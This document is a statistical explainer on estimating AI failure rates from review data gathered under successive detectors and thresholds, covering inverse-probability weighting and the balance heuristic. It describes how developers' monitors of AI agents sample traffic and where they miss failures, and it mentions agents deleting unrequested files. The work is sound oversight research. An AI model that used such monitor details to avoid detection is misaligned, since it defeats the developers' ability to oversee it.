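# Pooling failure data collected under successive detectors and changing thresholds

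## How one failure dataset comes to hold several samples

Developers of AI systems keep collections of their systems' failures, such as an answer that breaks a safety policy or an agent that deletes files nobody asked it to touch. They use these collections to train safeguards and to estimate how often a system fails. Such failures are rare, and reading outputs at random finds too few of them, so developers use a classifier to pick out suspicious outputs for experts to review. Building a collection takes months or years, and during that time the developers replace the classifier and change how suspicious an output must look before an expert sees it. The reviewed outputs all go into one dataset, which therefore contains several samples, each biased towards what the classifier in use at the time tended to flag. Survey statisticians have long had methods for describing a population from samples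 with unequal chances of selection, and those methods apply here too if the chances are known.

### From score to review

An *output* is one item the AI system produces, such as an answer, a conversation or the full record of an agent's work on a task. A *detector* is a classifier that scores each output by how likely it is to be a failure. The developer picks a *threshold*, flags every output whose score reaches it, and sends the flagged outputs to review.

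*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Reflection AI that reads a language model's internal activations. The detector computes a score between 0 and 1 at every token (a word or piece of a word) and flags the record at the first token whose score exceeds a threshold. The researchers choose the threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of the harmless records in a validation set. The threshold therefore depends on how many false alarms they will accept.

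A flag marks an output for review, and only an expert's verdict establishes whether that output is a failure. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a system that checks the actions of AI agents, warns developers that the system can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. When failures are rare, false alarms may outnumber real ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to medical screening, where an accurate test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has can still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

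The unflagged outputs are harder to learn about, because by default nobody looks at them. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covers 99.9% of that traffic and passes the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes, according to *How we monitor internal coding agents*. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, adds that in five months the monitor examined tens of millions of agent records, raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, and flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That agreement is limited evidence that the monitor catches most failures, because the comparison leaves out any failure that both the monitor and employees missed. To find such failures, a developer needs a *random audit*, in which reviewers also read a small random share of the unflagged outputs.

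### Why detectors and thresholds change

Newer models make better detectors. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, tested how well OpenAI models of different generations detected misbehaviour in a test set of conversations. Their F1 score, which combines the share of real problems found with the share of flags that were right, rose from o1 to o3 to GPT-5. Sheahan concluded that o1, then about a year old, had not been capable enough for the task. A developer who gets a result like that will replace the detector.

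The definition of a failure also changes. In one experiment in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a safety policy gained a clause that made it a violation for an assistant merely to agree to help with a harmful request. Two classifiers trained to detect only harmful content caught violations of the new clause about twelve percentage points less often than violations of the clauses they were trained on. A developer can retrain the classifier or, as the paper proposes, add a correction on top of it, and either step changes which outputs get flagged. Sometimes the monitored traffic changes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announces both an updated classifier for some training environments and monitoring of most other internal agent use.

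A threshold can change while the detector stays the same. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers does not, the developer has to raise the threshold or let a backlog grow. A new detector usually brings a new threshold too, since a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing from one version to the next. Developers often deal with this by setting each version's threshold to produce a target flag rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated several of Anthropic's detectors for weapons-related content to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. When they ran their final system on production traffic in shadow mode, without letting it act on what it found, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges (500 per million), compared with 0.38% (3,800 per million) for the previous generation.

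If experts had reviewed every flag from both generations of detector and put the results in one file, most of the results would come from the older detector, for reasons unrelated to how often the underlying model failed. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures on distress among ChatGPT users, noting that its tools change and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones.

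### Batches, selection rules and scan totals

The reviewed outputs that a developer collects while one detector version and one threshold are in force form a *batch*. Every batch has a *selection rule*, the function that gives, for any output, the chance that experts review it in that batch. The value of the rule for a particular output x in batch k is its *inclusion probability*, written π_k(x). If experts review everything with a score s_k(x) at or above the threshold t_k, and audit a share a of the rest, the rule is

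π_k(x) = 1 if s_k(x) ≥ t_k, and π_k(x) = a otherwise.

This formula does not include the expert's verdict, so two outputs with the same score have the same chance of review, whether or not they turn out to be failures.

Each batch also needs its *scan total* N_k, the number of outputs that detector version k examined, whether or not it flagged them. Fifty failures among 10,000 scanned outputs suggest a very different system from fifty among a million, but the reviewed outputs alone don't show which case applies.

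Selection rules in use have more parts than this. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of that name, lists two monitors that run over internal traffic at several sampling rates. The one built on Opus 4.6 reads all extended-thinking completions from common agent software and 5% of another group of completions. The one built on Opus 4.8 reads 25% of impactful tool calls by coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and 0.02% of everything else, though it samples this last group inconsistently. A second stage filters out false alarms and leaves about 50 agent records a week for researchers to read. Before accounting for flagging and filtering, a record from the 25% group represents four records and one from the 0.2% group represents 500. An inconsistent rate is worse because the exact inclusion probability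 is unknown, and records missing for this reason need their own methods.

### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early pipeline of this kind that is among the best documented. Its purpose was to collect labelled examples from real traffic for OpenAI's classifier of sexual, hateful, violent and similar content. Random sampling would have found few of them. Hateful threats occurred in 0.017% of the user prompts sampled, so finding a hundred would have meant reading nearly 600,000 prompts.

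The team drew a large random sample of production data, masked personal information, and scored the data with the latest version of the classifier. Three parallel pipelines then selected samples for annotators to label. The first selected at random from all the data, the second selected at random from samples whose score in some category exceeded a threshold, and the third selected samples with scores near 0.5, where the classification was most uncertain. The team merged the selections and reweighted them by metadata to make the result more varied. It also changed the mix of pipelines over time as traffic shifted and different categories became the priority.

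Markov and colleagues measured the benefit of guided selection by running the procedure twice, once with the pipelines and once with purely random selection. Each run started from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they trained a classifier, scored 500,000 production samples with it, chose about 2,000 for labelling, and added them to the training set. About 40% of the samples from the guided run contained at least one kind of undesired content, against 3.4% of the random ones, and the classifier from the guided run improved more in every category.

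Guided selection clearly helped training, but the guided sample overstates undesired content in the traffic about twelvefold. No single correction factor would fix this, because the overstatement ranges from about 10 times in one category to about 22 times in another. The sample's roughly 6,000 production examples also don't share a selection rule, because each round scored the traffic with a newly trained classifier. An example with little chance of selection in round one may have been almost certain to be selected in round three. The team kept the random pipeline so that some of the data would still reflect the real distribution. That pipeline serves much the same purpose as a random audit, except that it draws from all outputs and not only the unflagged ones.

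### Inverse-probability weighting under one rule

In a single batch with a known selection rule, each reviewed output should be weighted by the inverse of its inclusion probability. If an output had a probability of 0.01 of being reviewed, experts see on average one in a hundred outputs like it, so it should count a hundred times. An output that was certain to be reviewed should count once.

To see why this works, number the scanned outputs from 1 to N. Let y_i be 1 if output i is a failure and 0 if it is not, and let R_i be 1 if experts review it and 0 if they do not, so that R_i equals 1 with probability π(x_i). Then

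estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ R_i · y_i / π(x_i)

expected value = (1/N) Σ π(x_i) · y_i / π(x_i) = (1/N) Σ y_i = true failure rate.

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Only reviewed outputs contribute, since R_i is 0 for all the others, so the developer can compute it from the batch, the selection rule and the scan total. A poor detector makes the estimate noisier but leaves it correct on average, provided every failure had some chance of review. A failure with π(x_i) = 0 never enters the sum, so outputs that no version could catch are a separate problem.

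Pinterest has used this kind of weighting every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. A risk score from production classifiers raises an item's chance of entering the day's sample but is never used as the item's label. A small constant in the sampling formula keeps every item's chance above zero. Because the estimate divides by these chances, it remains comparable from month to month while Pinterest changes its enforcement thresholds, and a less accurate risk score can widen the confidence intervals instead of biasing the estimate.

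A coarser version works for one-off studies. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) drew 200 suspected violations and 1,000 likely non-violations for each content category they examined at Cisco. This design made one in six sampled conversations a suspected violation, however rare violations were in the traffic, so the researchers reweighted by the population base rate to get realistic figures.

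### The running example

A developer runs detector version 1 on 100,000 outputs and then version 2 on another 100,000 from the same, unchanged system, so N_1 and N_2 are both 100,000. The total is of the same order of magnitude as the number of outputs OpenAI uses per model to estimate failure rates in production. Experts review every flagged output, and a random audit covers 1% of the rest. The outputs fall into four kinds that the developer cannot observe, which differ in how often they are failures and in which version flags them.

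| Kind | Outputs per 100,000 | Failures among them | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | flags | flags |
| B | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | flags | does not flag |
| C | 2,000 | 400 (20%) | does not flag | flags |
| D | 96,000 | 96 (0.1%) | does not flag | does not flag |
| All | 100,000 | 1,096 | 2,000 flags | 3,000 flags |

The *failure rate*, meaning the share of all outputs that are failures, is 1.096%. That is the quantity the developer wants to estimate.

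Batch 1 contains 2,000 flagged outputs and 980 from the audit. Batch 2 contains 3,000 flagged outputs and 970 from the audit. The pool holds 6,950 reviewed outputs. The counts below are averages over many repetitions of the exercise, so kind D can contribute a fraction of a failure.

| Kind | Reviewed in batch 1 | Reviewed in batch 2 | Failures in the pool | Share of the pool's failures | Share of all failures |
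|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 66.4% | 45.6% |
| B | 1,000 | 10 | 101 | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| C | 20 | 2,000 | 404 | 26.8% | 36.5% |
| D | 960 | 960 | 1.92 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| All | 2,980 | 3,970 | 1,506.92 | 100% | 100% |

About 21.7% of the reviewed outputs are failures, nearly twenty times the true rate. The mix of failures is also wrong, since kind A makes up two thirds of the failures in the pool but fewer than half of those in the system. Kind D makes up roughly one in eleven of the system's failures but is almost absent from the pool, so a team that used the raw pool to decide what to fix would never get to it.

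Comparing the batches with each other is no safer. Experts find 600 failures among the flagged outputs of batch 1 and 900 among those of batch 2. The count rises by 50% even though the system has not changed, because version 1 of the detector flags 55% of all failures and version 2 flags 82%. The share of flags that turn out to be failures does not reveal this difference, since it is 30% for both versions.

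Inverse-probability weighting corrects each batch separately. In batch 1, the 600 flagged failures count once each, and the audit finds 4.96 failures on average, which count 100 times each. This gives 600 + 496 = 1,096 failures per 100,000 outputs. In batch 2, the sum is 900 + 196, again 1,096. Without the audit, the developer would have estimated the failure rate at 0.6% in batch 1 and 0.9% in batch 2. The corrections depend on about seven failures among the 1,950 outputs audited across both batches.

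These calculations assume that the experts never make mistakes, which is a demanding assumption when the audit contains so few failures. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of items are true violations, a labeller who wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless items as violations makes about half of all recorded violations false. Kind D also has a failure rate of 0.1%. In every 100,000 outputs, a reviewer with that error rate would add about 96 false failures from kind D alone, as many as the real ones. The rest of the example still assumes perfect reviewers, so that any error in an estimate comes from selection.

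Pooling creates a problem that the one-rule formula does not cover. An output of kind C has an inclusion probability of 0.01 under version 1 and 1 under version 2. The pool holds 20 such outputs from batch 1 and 2,000 from batch 2, and nothing in their content distinguishes the two groups. The developer has to decide whether to count each of the 20 a hundred times as much as each of the 2,000.

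## Weighting by the rule that caught an output, or by all the rules together

*Own-batch weighting* weights each output by the inverse of its inclusion probability in the batch that caught it. Each of the 20 kind C outputs from version 1's audit counts 100 times, and each of the 2,000 that version 2 flagged counts once. The *balance heuristic* uses the inverse of each output's average inclusion probability over all batches, so all 2,020 count 1.98 times each. Both methods are unbiased, meaning that their estimates would average out to the true failure rate if the developer repeated the whole collection many times. But they rest on different assumptions and require the developer to keep different things.

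### Own-batch weighting

Write N for the sum of the scan totals, which is 200,000 in the running example. Let y_ki and R_ki mark failures and reviewed outputs as before, now for output i of batch k. Then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_i R_ki · y_ki / π_k(x_ki)

where the inner sum runs over all N_k outputs that version k scanned. This is the Horvitz–Thompson formula for a single batch, applied to each batch in turn and added up.

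The proof treats the scanned outputs as fixed, so the only randomness is in which outputs are reviewed. As in the proof for one batch, π_k(x_ki) cancels and each term has expected value y_ki. Within batch k, these expected values sum to the number of failures that version k scanned. Summing over batches and dividing by N gives the share of failures in everything the developer scanned. In the example, that is (1,096 + 1,096) / 200,000, or 1.096%.

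The proof involves no comparison between batches. For example, if version 1 had scanned customer-service chats in spring and version 2 had scanned coding sessions in autumn, the estimate would still be right on average for the two kinds of traffic combined.

The cancellation requires every failure in batch k to have some chance of review in that batch, that is, π_k(x) must be above zero. Data from other batches can't make up for a failure that had no chance of review in its own. Harmless outputs don't need a chance of review, because they add nothing to the sum.

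Suppose the developer had skipped the random audit in batch 2. Version 2 doesn't flag kinds B and D, so batch 2 would yield 900 failures instead of 1,096, and the pooled estimate would fall to (1,096 + 900) / 200,000, or 0.998%. Batch 1 alone would still give the right answer on average, but using only batch 1 would mean discarding 3,000 expert verdicts from batch 2, including every kind C failure that version 2 flagged.

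### The balance heuristic

The balance heuristic gives a reviewed output x the weight

w(x) = N / Σ_k N_k π_k(x)

and the estimate is

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ w(x) · y

where the sum runs over all reviewed outputs in the pool, whichever batch they came from. Dividing Σ_k N_k π_k(x) by N gives the average inclusion probability of x, with each batch counted by its scan total. A detector version that scanned a million outputs therefore influences the average ten times as much as one that scanned 100,000.

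To prove this, we need to describe the population as well as the review. Let p(x) be the density of outputs in the population. If there are only a few kinds of output, p(x) is the share of outputs of each kind. Let m(x) be the chance that an output like x is a failure. The true failure rate is the sum of p(x) m(x) over all x, or the integral if x varies continuously. In the example, kind C has p = 0.02 and m = 0.2.

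Start with one batch. Of the N_k outputs that version k scans, N_k p(x) are like x on average. Experts review a share π_k(x) of those, and a share m(x) of the reviewed ones are failures, because the selection rule takes no account of the verdict. Batch k thus contributes on average

N_k p(x) π_k(x) m(x)

reviewed failures like x. For kind C that is 100,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 4 from batch 1 and 100,000 × 0.02 × 1 × 0.2 = 400 from batch 2.

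Next, add up the batches. Since p(x) and m(x) are the same in each, they come out of the sum, and the pool contains on average

p(x) m(x) · Σ_k N_k π_k(x)

failures like x, or 404 of kind C. Each of them carries the same weight, N / Σ_k N_k π_k(x). Multiplying cancels the sum over batches and leaves N p(x) m(x). For kind C, 404 × 1.98 gives 800, which is the number of kind C failures among the 200,000 scanned outputs. Adding up over all x and dividing by N leaves the sum of p(x) m(x), which is the true failure rate.

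The balance heuristic requires only that the sum Σ_k N_k π_k(x) be above zero, so one batch with some chance of catching x is enough. The *coverage* of a pool is the set of outputs that had some chance of review in at least one batch. The balance heuristic is unbiased as long as the coverage includes every kind of failure.

The two methods differ when batch 2 has no audit. The weight of kind B then changes from 1.98 to 2, and the weight of kind D from 100 to 200, since only version 1's audit can catch kind D. On average, the pool would hold 1,000 failures of kind A, 100 of kind B, 404 of kind C and 0.96 of kind D. Weighted, these come to 1,000 + 200 + 800 + 192 = 2,192 failures, and 2,192 / 200,000 is again 1.096%. The developer keeps all the verdicts from batch 2 and still gets the right answer on average, although batch 2 alone cannot catch two of the four kinds. If neither batch had an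 audit, no rule could catch kind D, and neither method could recover it.

The balance heuristic has this wider tolerance, but its proof assumed that p(x) and m(x) were the same in every batch, which own-batch weighting did not require. If kind C became more common between the two batches, the balance heuristic could be biased even though own-batch weighting was not.

### Both methods on the running example

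In the table below, the two columns headed "total" multiply the average number of failures the experts find by the weight of each.

| Kind | Own-batch weight, batch 1 | Own-batch weight, batch 2 | Balance weight | Own-batch total | Balance total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 + 500 = 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| B | 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 100 × 1 + 1 × 100 = 200 | 101 × 1.98 = 200 |
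| C | 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 4 × 100 + 400 × 1 = 800 | 404 × 1.98 = 800 |
| D | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 + 96 = 192 | 1.92 × 100 = 192 |
| All | | | | 2,192 | 2,192 |

Both totals give 2,192 / 200,000 = 1.096%. The methods weight kinds A and D identically, because the two versions treat them alike, and differ only on kinds B and C, which one version flags and the other does not. An output of kind C from version 1's audit weighs 100 under own-batch weighting and 200,000 / (1,000 + 100,000) = 1.98 under the balance heuristic. Roughly, under own-batch weighting that output represents a hundred others that version 1 let through, while its weight under the balance heuristic is smaller because version 2 later caught many similar outputs.

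The same weights also correct the mix of failures. Under either method, the weighted shares are 1,000 / 2,192 (45.6%) for kind A and 192 / 2,192 (8.8%) for kind D, which are their true shares.

A developer can check the weights without knowing the true failure rate. If every output had some chance of review, the weights of all reviewed outputs, including harmless ones, should add up to about N. In the example, the balance weights add up to 2,000 for kind A, 2,000 for B, 4,000 for C and 192,000 for D, for a total of 200,000. A sum far from N points to an error in a threshold, an audit rate or a scan total.

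### Where the balance heuristic comes from

*Optimally Combining Sampling Techniques for Monte Carlo Rendering* (Veach and Guibas, 1995) introduced the method for computer graphics programs that calculate how light falls on a scene. Such a program has to add up the light reaching a point from every direction. This integral is too complicated to solve exactly, so the program estimates it from randomly chosen directions.

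Eric Veach developed the theory further in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Monte Carlo Methods for Light Transport Simulation* (1997). Its chapter *Multiple Importance Sampling* begins with the example of a glossy surface under a lamp. The program can sample either directions that the surface reflects strongly or points on the lamp. Sampling the lamp works far better when the lamp is small and the surface fairly matt, while sampling by reflection works far better when the lamp is large and the surface highly polished. A picture usually contains both situations and many in between. Programmers used to divide the problem into regions and assign one sampling technique to each. Veach and Guibas instead used every technique wherever it could produce samples, and weighted the samples afterwards.

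The general recipe takes n_k draws from a density q_k, for each of several densities. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, write it for the average of a quantity f over a population with density p:

estimate = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i ω_k(x_ki) · f(x_ki) p(x_ki) / q_k(x_ki)

The functions ω_k(x) set how much weight each density gets at x. They must add up to 1 wherever f(x) p(x) is not 0, and ω_k(x) must be 0 wherever q_k(x) is 0, because q_k cannot produce those points. Veach proves that the estimate is then unbiased. Averaging over draws from q_k cancels the q_k in the denominator and leaves the integral of ω_k(x) f(x) p(x). Because the ω_k add up to 1, summing these integrals over k gives the integral of f(x) p(x), which is the quantity being estimated.

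The balance heuristic is the choice

ω_k(x) = n_k q_k(x) / Σ_j n_j q_j(x)

so that each density gets responsibility in proportion to how many draws near x it can expect to produce. Putting this into the recipe cancels n_k and q_k, and every draw ends up with the coefficient p(x) / Σ_j n_j q_j(x). He and Owen point out that this coefficient doesn't depend on which density the draw came from.

To carry this over to a pool of failures, let f(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Let c_k be the share of scanned outputs that experts review in batch k, 2.98% for batch 1 and 3.97% for batch 2. The reviewed outputs then have the density q_k(x) = π_k(x) p(x) / c_k, and on average there are n_k = N_k c_k of them. Multiplying the two cancels c_k:

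n_k q_k(x) = N_k π_k(x) p(x).

Kind C makes up 20 of the 2,980 reviewed outputs in batch 1 and 2,000 of the 3,970 in batch 2, so the left side is 20 and 2,000. The right side gives the same numbers, with 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20 for batch 1 and 100,000 × 1 × 0.02 = 2,000 for batch 2.

The density p(x) now appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the coefficient p(x) / Σ_k n_k q_k(x), so it cancels, leaving 1 / Σ_k N_k π_k(x), which is w(x) / N. This makes the method usable here, because the developer doesn't need to know the density of all the answers a language model might give, which nobody can write down.

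In the graphics setting, Veach assumes that the programmer fixes the number of draws n_k in advance, whereas here the number of outputs that experts review depends on what comes in. But the developer knows N_k, and the proof in the previous subsections relies only on N_k.

Own-batch weighting belongs to the same family, with the constant share ω_k(x) = N_k / N. In the example, it assigns half of kind C to each batch, even though batch 1 includes only 20 reviewed outputs of that kind. The balance heuristic assigns about 1% of kind C to batch 1 and about 99% to batch 2. Because a constant share is never 0, the second condition requires that no batch have a blind spot, which is the coverage requirement of own-batch weighting. The older graphics practice of dividing up the regions would also give a valid estimate here. The developer would take kind B from batch 1 only and kind C from batch 2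 only, and would ignore the 30 audited outputs of those kinds from the other batch. However, the developer has to draw the boundaries by hand, and a fixed division can be a poor one.

Veach proved that no other unbiased choice of ω_k can have a much lower variance than the balance heuristic. The film industry adopted the method so widely that, according to He and Owen, the citation for Veach's 2014 technical Oscar mentioned it. Statisticians are still working on the weights, and part of LLorente and Martino's 2026 survey, *Optimality in importance sampling*, covers optimal weights for several densities at once.

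### What the developer has to keep

For own-batch weighting, the developer needs to log each reviewed output's batch and its inclusion probability in that batch. Under the simple rule of the running example, a note of how the output reached the experts is enough to recover the probability, since a flagged output had probability 1 and an audited one 0.01. No detector has to run again, so the developer could delete version 1 as soon as version 2 replaces it. The developer does have to keep the log, because a kind C output without its entry could have a weight of 1 or 100, and the developer couldn't tell which from its text.

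To compute w(x) with the balance heuristic, the developer needs π_k(x) for every batch, including batches that never contained x. The log of batch 1 records the score version 1 gave an output, but not the score version 2 would have given it. The developer therefore has to run every archived detector version on every output in the pool, which is called *re-scoring*, and compare each score with the threshold used for that batch. The weight doesn't depend on which batch an output came from, so merging the two batches and losing their labels wouldn't change it, provided the selection rules and each batch's scan total survived. Own-batch weighting doesn't need the separate scan totals, only their sum N.

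Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2020), in *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling*, describe the same trade-off in general terms. Weighting every draw as if it came from the mixture of all the densities takes more density evaluations than using only the density that produced it, but the estimate has lower variance.

The extra computing is modest at first. Version 1 has to score the 3,970 outputs from batch 2, and version 2 has to score the 2,980 from batch 1, which makes 6,950 new scores. The 193,050 outputs that nobody reviewed don't enter the sum, so they need no re-scoring. But the work grows roughly with the square of the number of batches. After ten batches of the same average size, the pool would hold 34,750 outputs, each needing scores from nine other versions, for a total of 312,750 new scores. Computing them would probably still cost little compared with the experts' time if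 the detector is a small classifier, but less so if it is a large language model reading long agent records.

Keeping old detectors working may be harder than paying for the computing. An archived version includes the model, the threshold, whatever cut, cleaned or reformatted the output before scoring, and the prompt if the detector is a language model. Some detectors need more than the output's text. Re-scoring an old record with one that reads internal activations, like Reflection AI's, would require either the stored activations or a working copy of the old model. If the sampling rate depends on the type of traffic, as it does for Anthropic's internal monitors, the developer would also have to work out which group each old output would have belonged to.

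Small errors in re-scoring can change the estimated failure rate a lot, because the inclusion probability jumps from 0.01 to 1 at the threshold. Suppose a slightly different software library pushes 1% of the 404 kind C failures just below version 2's threshold when the developer re-scores them. About four failures would then weigh 100 instead of 1.98, which would raise the weighted total by 396 and the estimated failure rate from 1.096% to 1.294%. The developer can check for such errors by running each version on its own batch and comparing the new scores with those in the log. In this example, nearly all the affected failures came from batch 2, and the log for that batch records that version 2 flagged them.

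If version 1 can't be recovered, the developer can still combine the two methods by using own-batch weights for batch 1 and the balance heuristic across the later batches, then averaging the two estimates in proportion to the number of outputs scanned for each. The result is unbiased if batch 1 covers every kind of failure and the later batches together do too. Re-scoring also assumes that a detector treats outputs in the pool like any others, which is no longer true once the developer has trained the detector on that pool.

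### Surveys of the sky with different brightness limits

Astronomers faced the same choice fifteen years before Veach and Guibas. They wanted to estimate the luminosity function, which is the number of galaxies or quasars per volume of space at each level of intrinsic brightness. A sky survey records only objects that appear brighter than its flux limit, which acts like a detector's threshold. The survey can detect an intrinsically bright quasar much farther away than a dim one, so its catalogue overrepresents bright quasars.

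Maarten Schmidt introduced the standard correction in 1968, and *Shedding Light on the Galaxy Luminosity Function* (Johnston, 2011) reviews it along with the many methods derived from it. For each object, the astronomer calculates V_max, the largest volume in which the object could have been and still passed the limit, and weights the object by 1/V_max. V_max corresponds to N_k π_k(x), since it measures the amount of searching that could have found an object of this sort.

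Few surveys both cover a lot of sky and reach very faint objects, so astronomers combine wide, shallow surveys with narrow, deep ones. Felten's 1976 paper, *On Schmidt's Vm estimator and other estimators of luminosity functions*, already gave results for combining several catalogues. Avni and Bahcall (1980) gave the full treatment in *Simultaneous analysis of several complete samples*, which distinguished two ways of combining samples. In what they called the incoherent way, as Johnston explains it, the astronomer keeps track of which sample each object came from. In the coherent way, the astronomer joins the samples into one and gives each object a new volume, V_a, which is the volume available to it in the joined sample. *Autofib Redshift Survey*, a study of how galaxies have changed over time, defines V_a as the sum of V_max over all the surveys in which the object could have been observed.

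An example with invented numbers shows how close this is to the balance heuristic. Suppose two surveys cover separate, equally large patches of sky, and the deep one has a flux limit four times lower. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the deep survey can detect a given quasar twice as far away, and so in eight times the volume. If the volumes are 1 and 8, an astronomer who goes by the parent survey gives such a quasar a weight of 1 if the shallow survey found it and 1/8 if the deep one did, and then has to average the two densities. The coherent method gives every such quasar a weight of 1/9, whichever survey found it. If there is one such quasar per unit of volume, the two surveys together find nine on average, and their weights add up to the correct density of 1.

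*A graphical analysis of the systematic error of classical binned methods* (Yuan and Wang, 2013) works through the case of objects too faint for the shallow survey to detect at any distance in the range under study. The shallow survey's term in V_a is then zero and the deep survey's term supplies the whole volume, just as version 1's audit alone can cover kind D when batch 2 has none. Page and Carrera, in *An improved method of constructing binned luminosity functions*, call coherent addition the most efficient way to combine areas with different flux limits.

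The astronomers Yuan and Wang simulated four surveys, with more than a million sources in total, of a population that changed with distance, and combined the surveys coherently. The estimates matched the true values for bright objects but were too low for the faintest objects in each range of distances. The surveys could detect only the nearer or brighter part of such a range, and more of the simulated objects lay in the part they missed. The weights correct for the volume searched, on the assumption that the part the surveys could detect resembles the part they couldn't. The balance heuristic makes a similar assumption when it uses one p(x) for all batches.

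### Two samples of young Americans

Survey statisticians describe almost the same choice that the developer faces. The US National Longitudinal Surveys programme (NLS) has followed 8,984 people, drawn from two samples, since 1997, when they were in or near their teens. In the cross-sectional sample, every household in the country had the same chance of selection. The supplemental sample was meant to add Black and Hispanic youths, and only they were eligible for it. A Black or Hispanic youth could therefore enter the study through either sample, while everyone else could enter only through the cross-sectional one.

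At first the statisticians weighted each person by the inverse of their selection probability in the sample they came from. Both samples represented all Black and Hispanic youths, so the statisticians needed a further adjustment to avoid counting those groups twice when merging the two. Their later method, "cumulating cases", weights each person by the inverse of the sum of their selection probabilities in the two samples. The NLS documentation dates the switch to the third round of interviews in one place and to the fourth in another. *Combining Samples versus Cumulating Cases*, a paper O'Muircheartaigh and Pedlow presented in 2002, compares the two strategies.

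Suppose a youth had one chance in 3,000 of entering the cross-sectional sample and one in 1,500 of entering the supplemental sample. Under the old method, the starting weight was 3,000 or 1,500, depending on the route. Under the new method, it is 1 / (1/3,000 + 1/1,500), or 1,000, by either route, so the merging step disappears. For a youth who was eligible only for the cross-sectional sample, the probability of entering the supplemental sample is zero, so the weight stays at 3,000. The documentation gives the same reason for the change that Paananen and colleagues give for mixture weights, which is that a weight that doesn't depend on the route varies less and makes the estimates more precise.

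The new weight is the balance heuristic for two samples from the same population. Both samples count equally in the average because both are drawn from all young people in the country. The factor N drops out when the statistician estimates a total instead of a rate.

The documentation describes the sum of the two probabilities as the chance of being in either sample, which is slightly wrong. For independent samples, that chance is the sum minus the product, and the sum is the expected number of times the person is selected. With chances of one in 3,000 and one in 1,500, the product is less than one in four million and makes no practical difference. It would matter a great deal in the running example, where a kind A output has probability 1 in each batch. The sum is then 2, which is the expected number of reviews but can't be a probability. The balance heuristic uses the sum because an output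 reviewed twice counts twice in the pool.

NLS recalculated the weights back to the first round but kept the original weights in the dataset, because researchers had already published results using them and others might want to reproduce those results.

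## How much precision the choice of weights gains or loses

Own-batch weighting and the balance heuristic both give the true failure rate on average, so the choice between them depends on how far a single estimate is likely to fall from it. The usual measure of this is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the whole collection. In the running example, the standard error is 12.1% of the true failure rate under own-batch weighting and 6.8% under the balance heuristic. Most estimates would fall within two standard errors of the true rate, which is between 0.83% and 1.36% under own-batch weighting and between 0.95% and 1.24% under the balance heuristic.

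### Where the error comes from

The number of rare events in a sample has a variance about equal to its average. So if the pool contains on average n failures with weight w each, they add about w²n to the variance of the weighted total. For example, the audit in batch 1 finds four kind C failures on average. With a weight of 100 each, they add 100² × 4 = 40,000.

| Kind | Own-batch weighting | Balance heuristic |
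|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 10,100 | 396 |
| C | 40,400 | 1,584 |
| D | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| All | 70,700 | 22,180 |

The standard errors are the square roots of the totals, 266 and 149, or 12.1% and 6.8% of the 2,192 failures among the scanned outputs. They include chance in both which outputs the system produced and which ones the audit picked. The audit contributes far more, since treating the 200,000 outputs as fixed would only lower the standard error of own-batch weighting from 12.1% to 11.9%.

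Under own-batch weighting, kind C accounts for 57% of the variance, and nearly all of that comes from the four failures found in the audit. A fifth audited failure would raise the estimated total by 100, even though version 2 has already found about 400 failures of the same kind. Under the balance heuristic, it would raise the total by only 1.98.

A developer could also reduce the standard error of own-batch weighting to 6.8% by raising the audit rate from 1% to about 3.3%, but experts would have to read roughly 4,600 more outputs. The balance heuristic reaches the same standard error with 6,950 new detector scores.

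Neither method reduces the variance from kind D, which accounts for 87% of what remains under the balance heuristic. Each kind D failure has a weight of 100 under both methods because only the audits find failures of this kind. Even if the other three kinds added no error, the standard error would still be 6.3%.

The pool contains so few kind D failures that the standard error is also hard to estimate from it. The audits find 1.92 of them on average, and about one time in seven they find none. In that case the balance estimate averages 1.00%, and the developer would calculate a standard error of only about 0.03 percentage points because the pool has no heavily weighted failures. The resulting interval, roughly 0.95% to 1.05%, misses the true rate of 1.096%. A safer upper limit allows for failures that the audits could have missed. If the audits found three such failures on average, they would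 still find none one time in twenty, so the limit could allow for three. With a weight of 100 each, they would add 0.15 percentage points to the estimate.

### Why the balance heuristic never has the larger variance

The balance heuristic has the smaller variance in the running example, and *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) proved that its variance is never the larger of the two. The paper studied systems such as ad placement, where each version of the software picks an action at random with known probabilities and logs the payoff. The logs of several old versions are then used to estimate how well a new version would do. The action probabilities correspond to inclusion probabilities.

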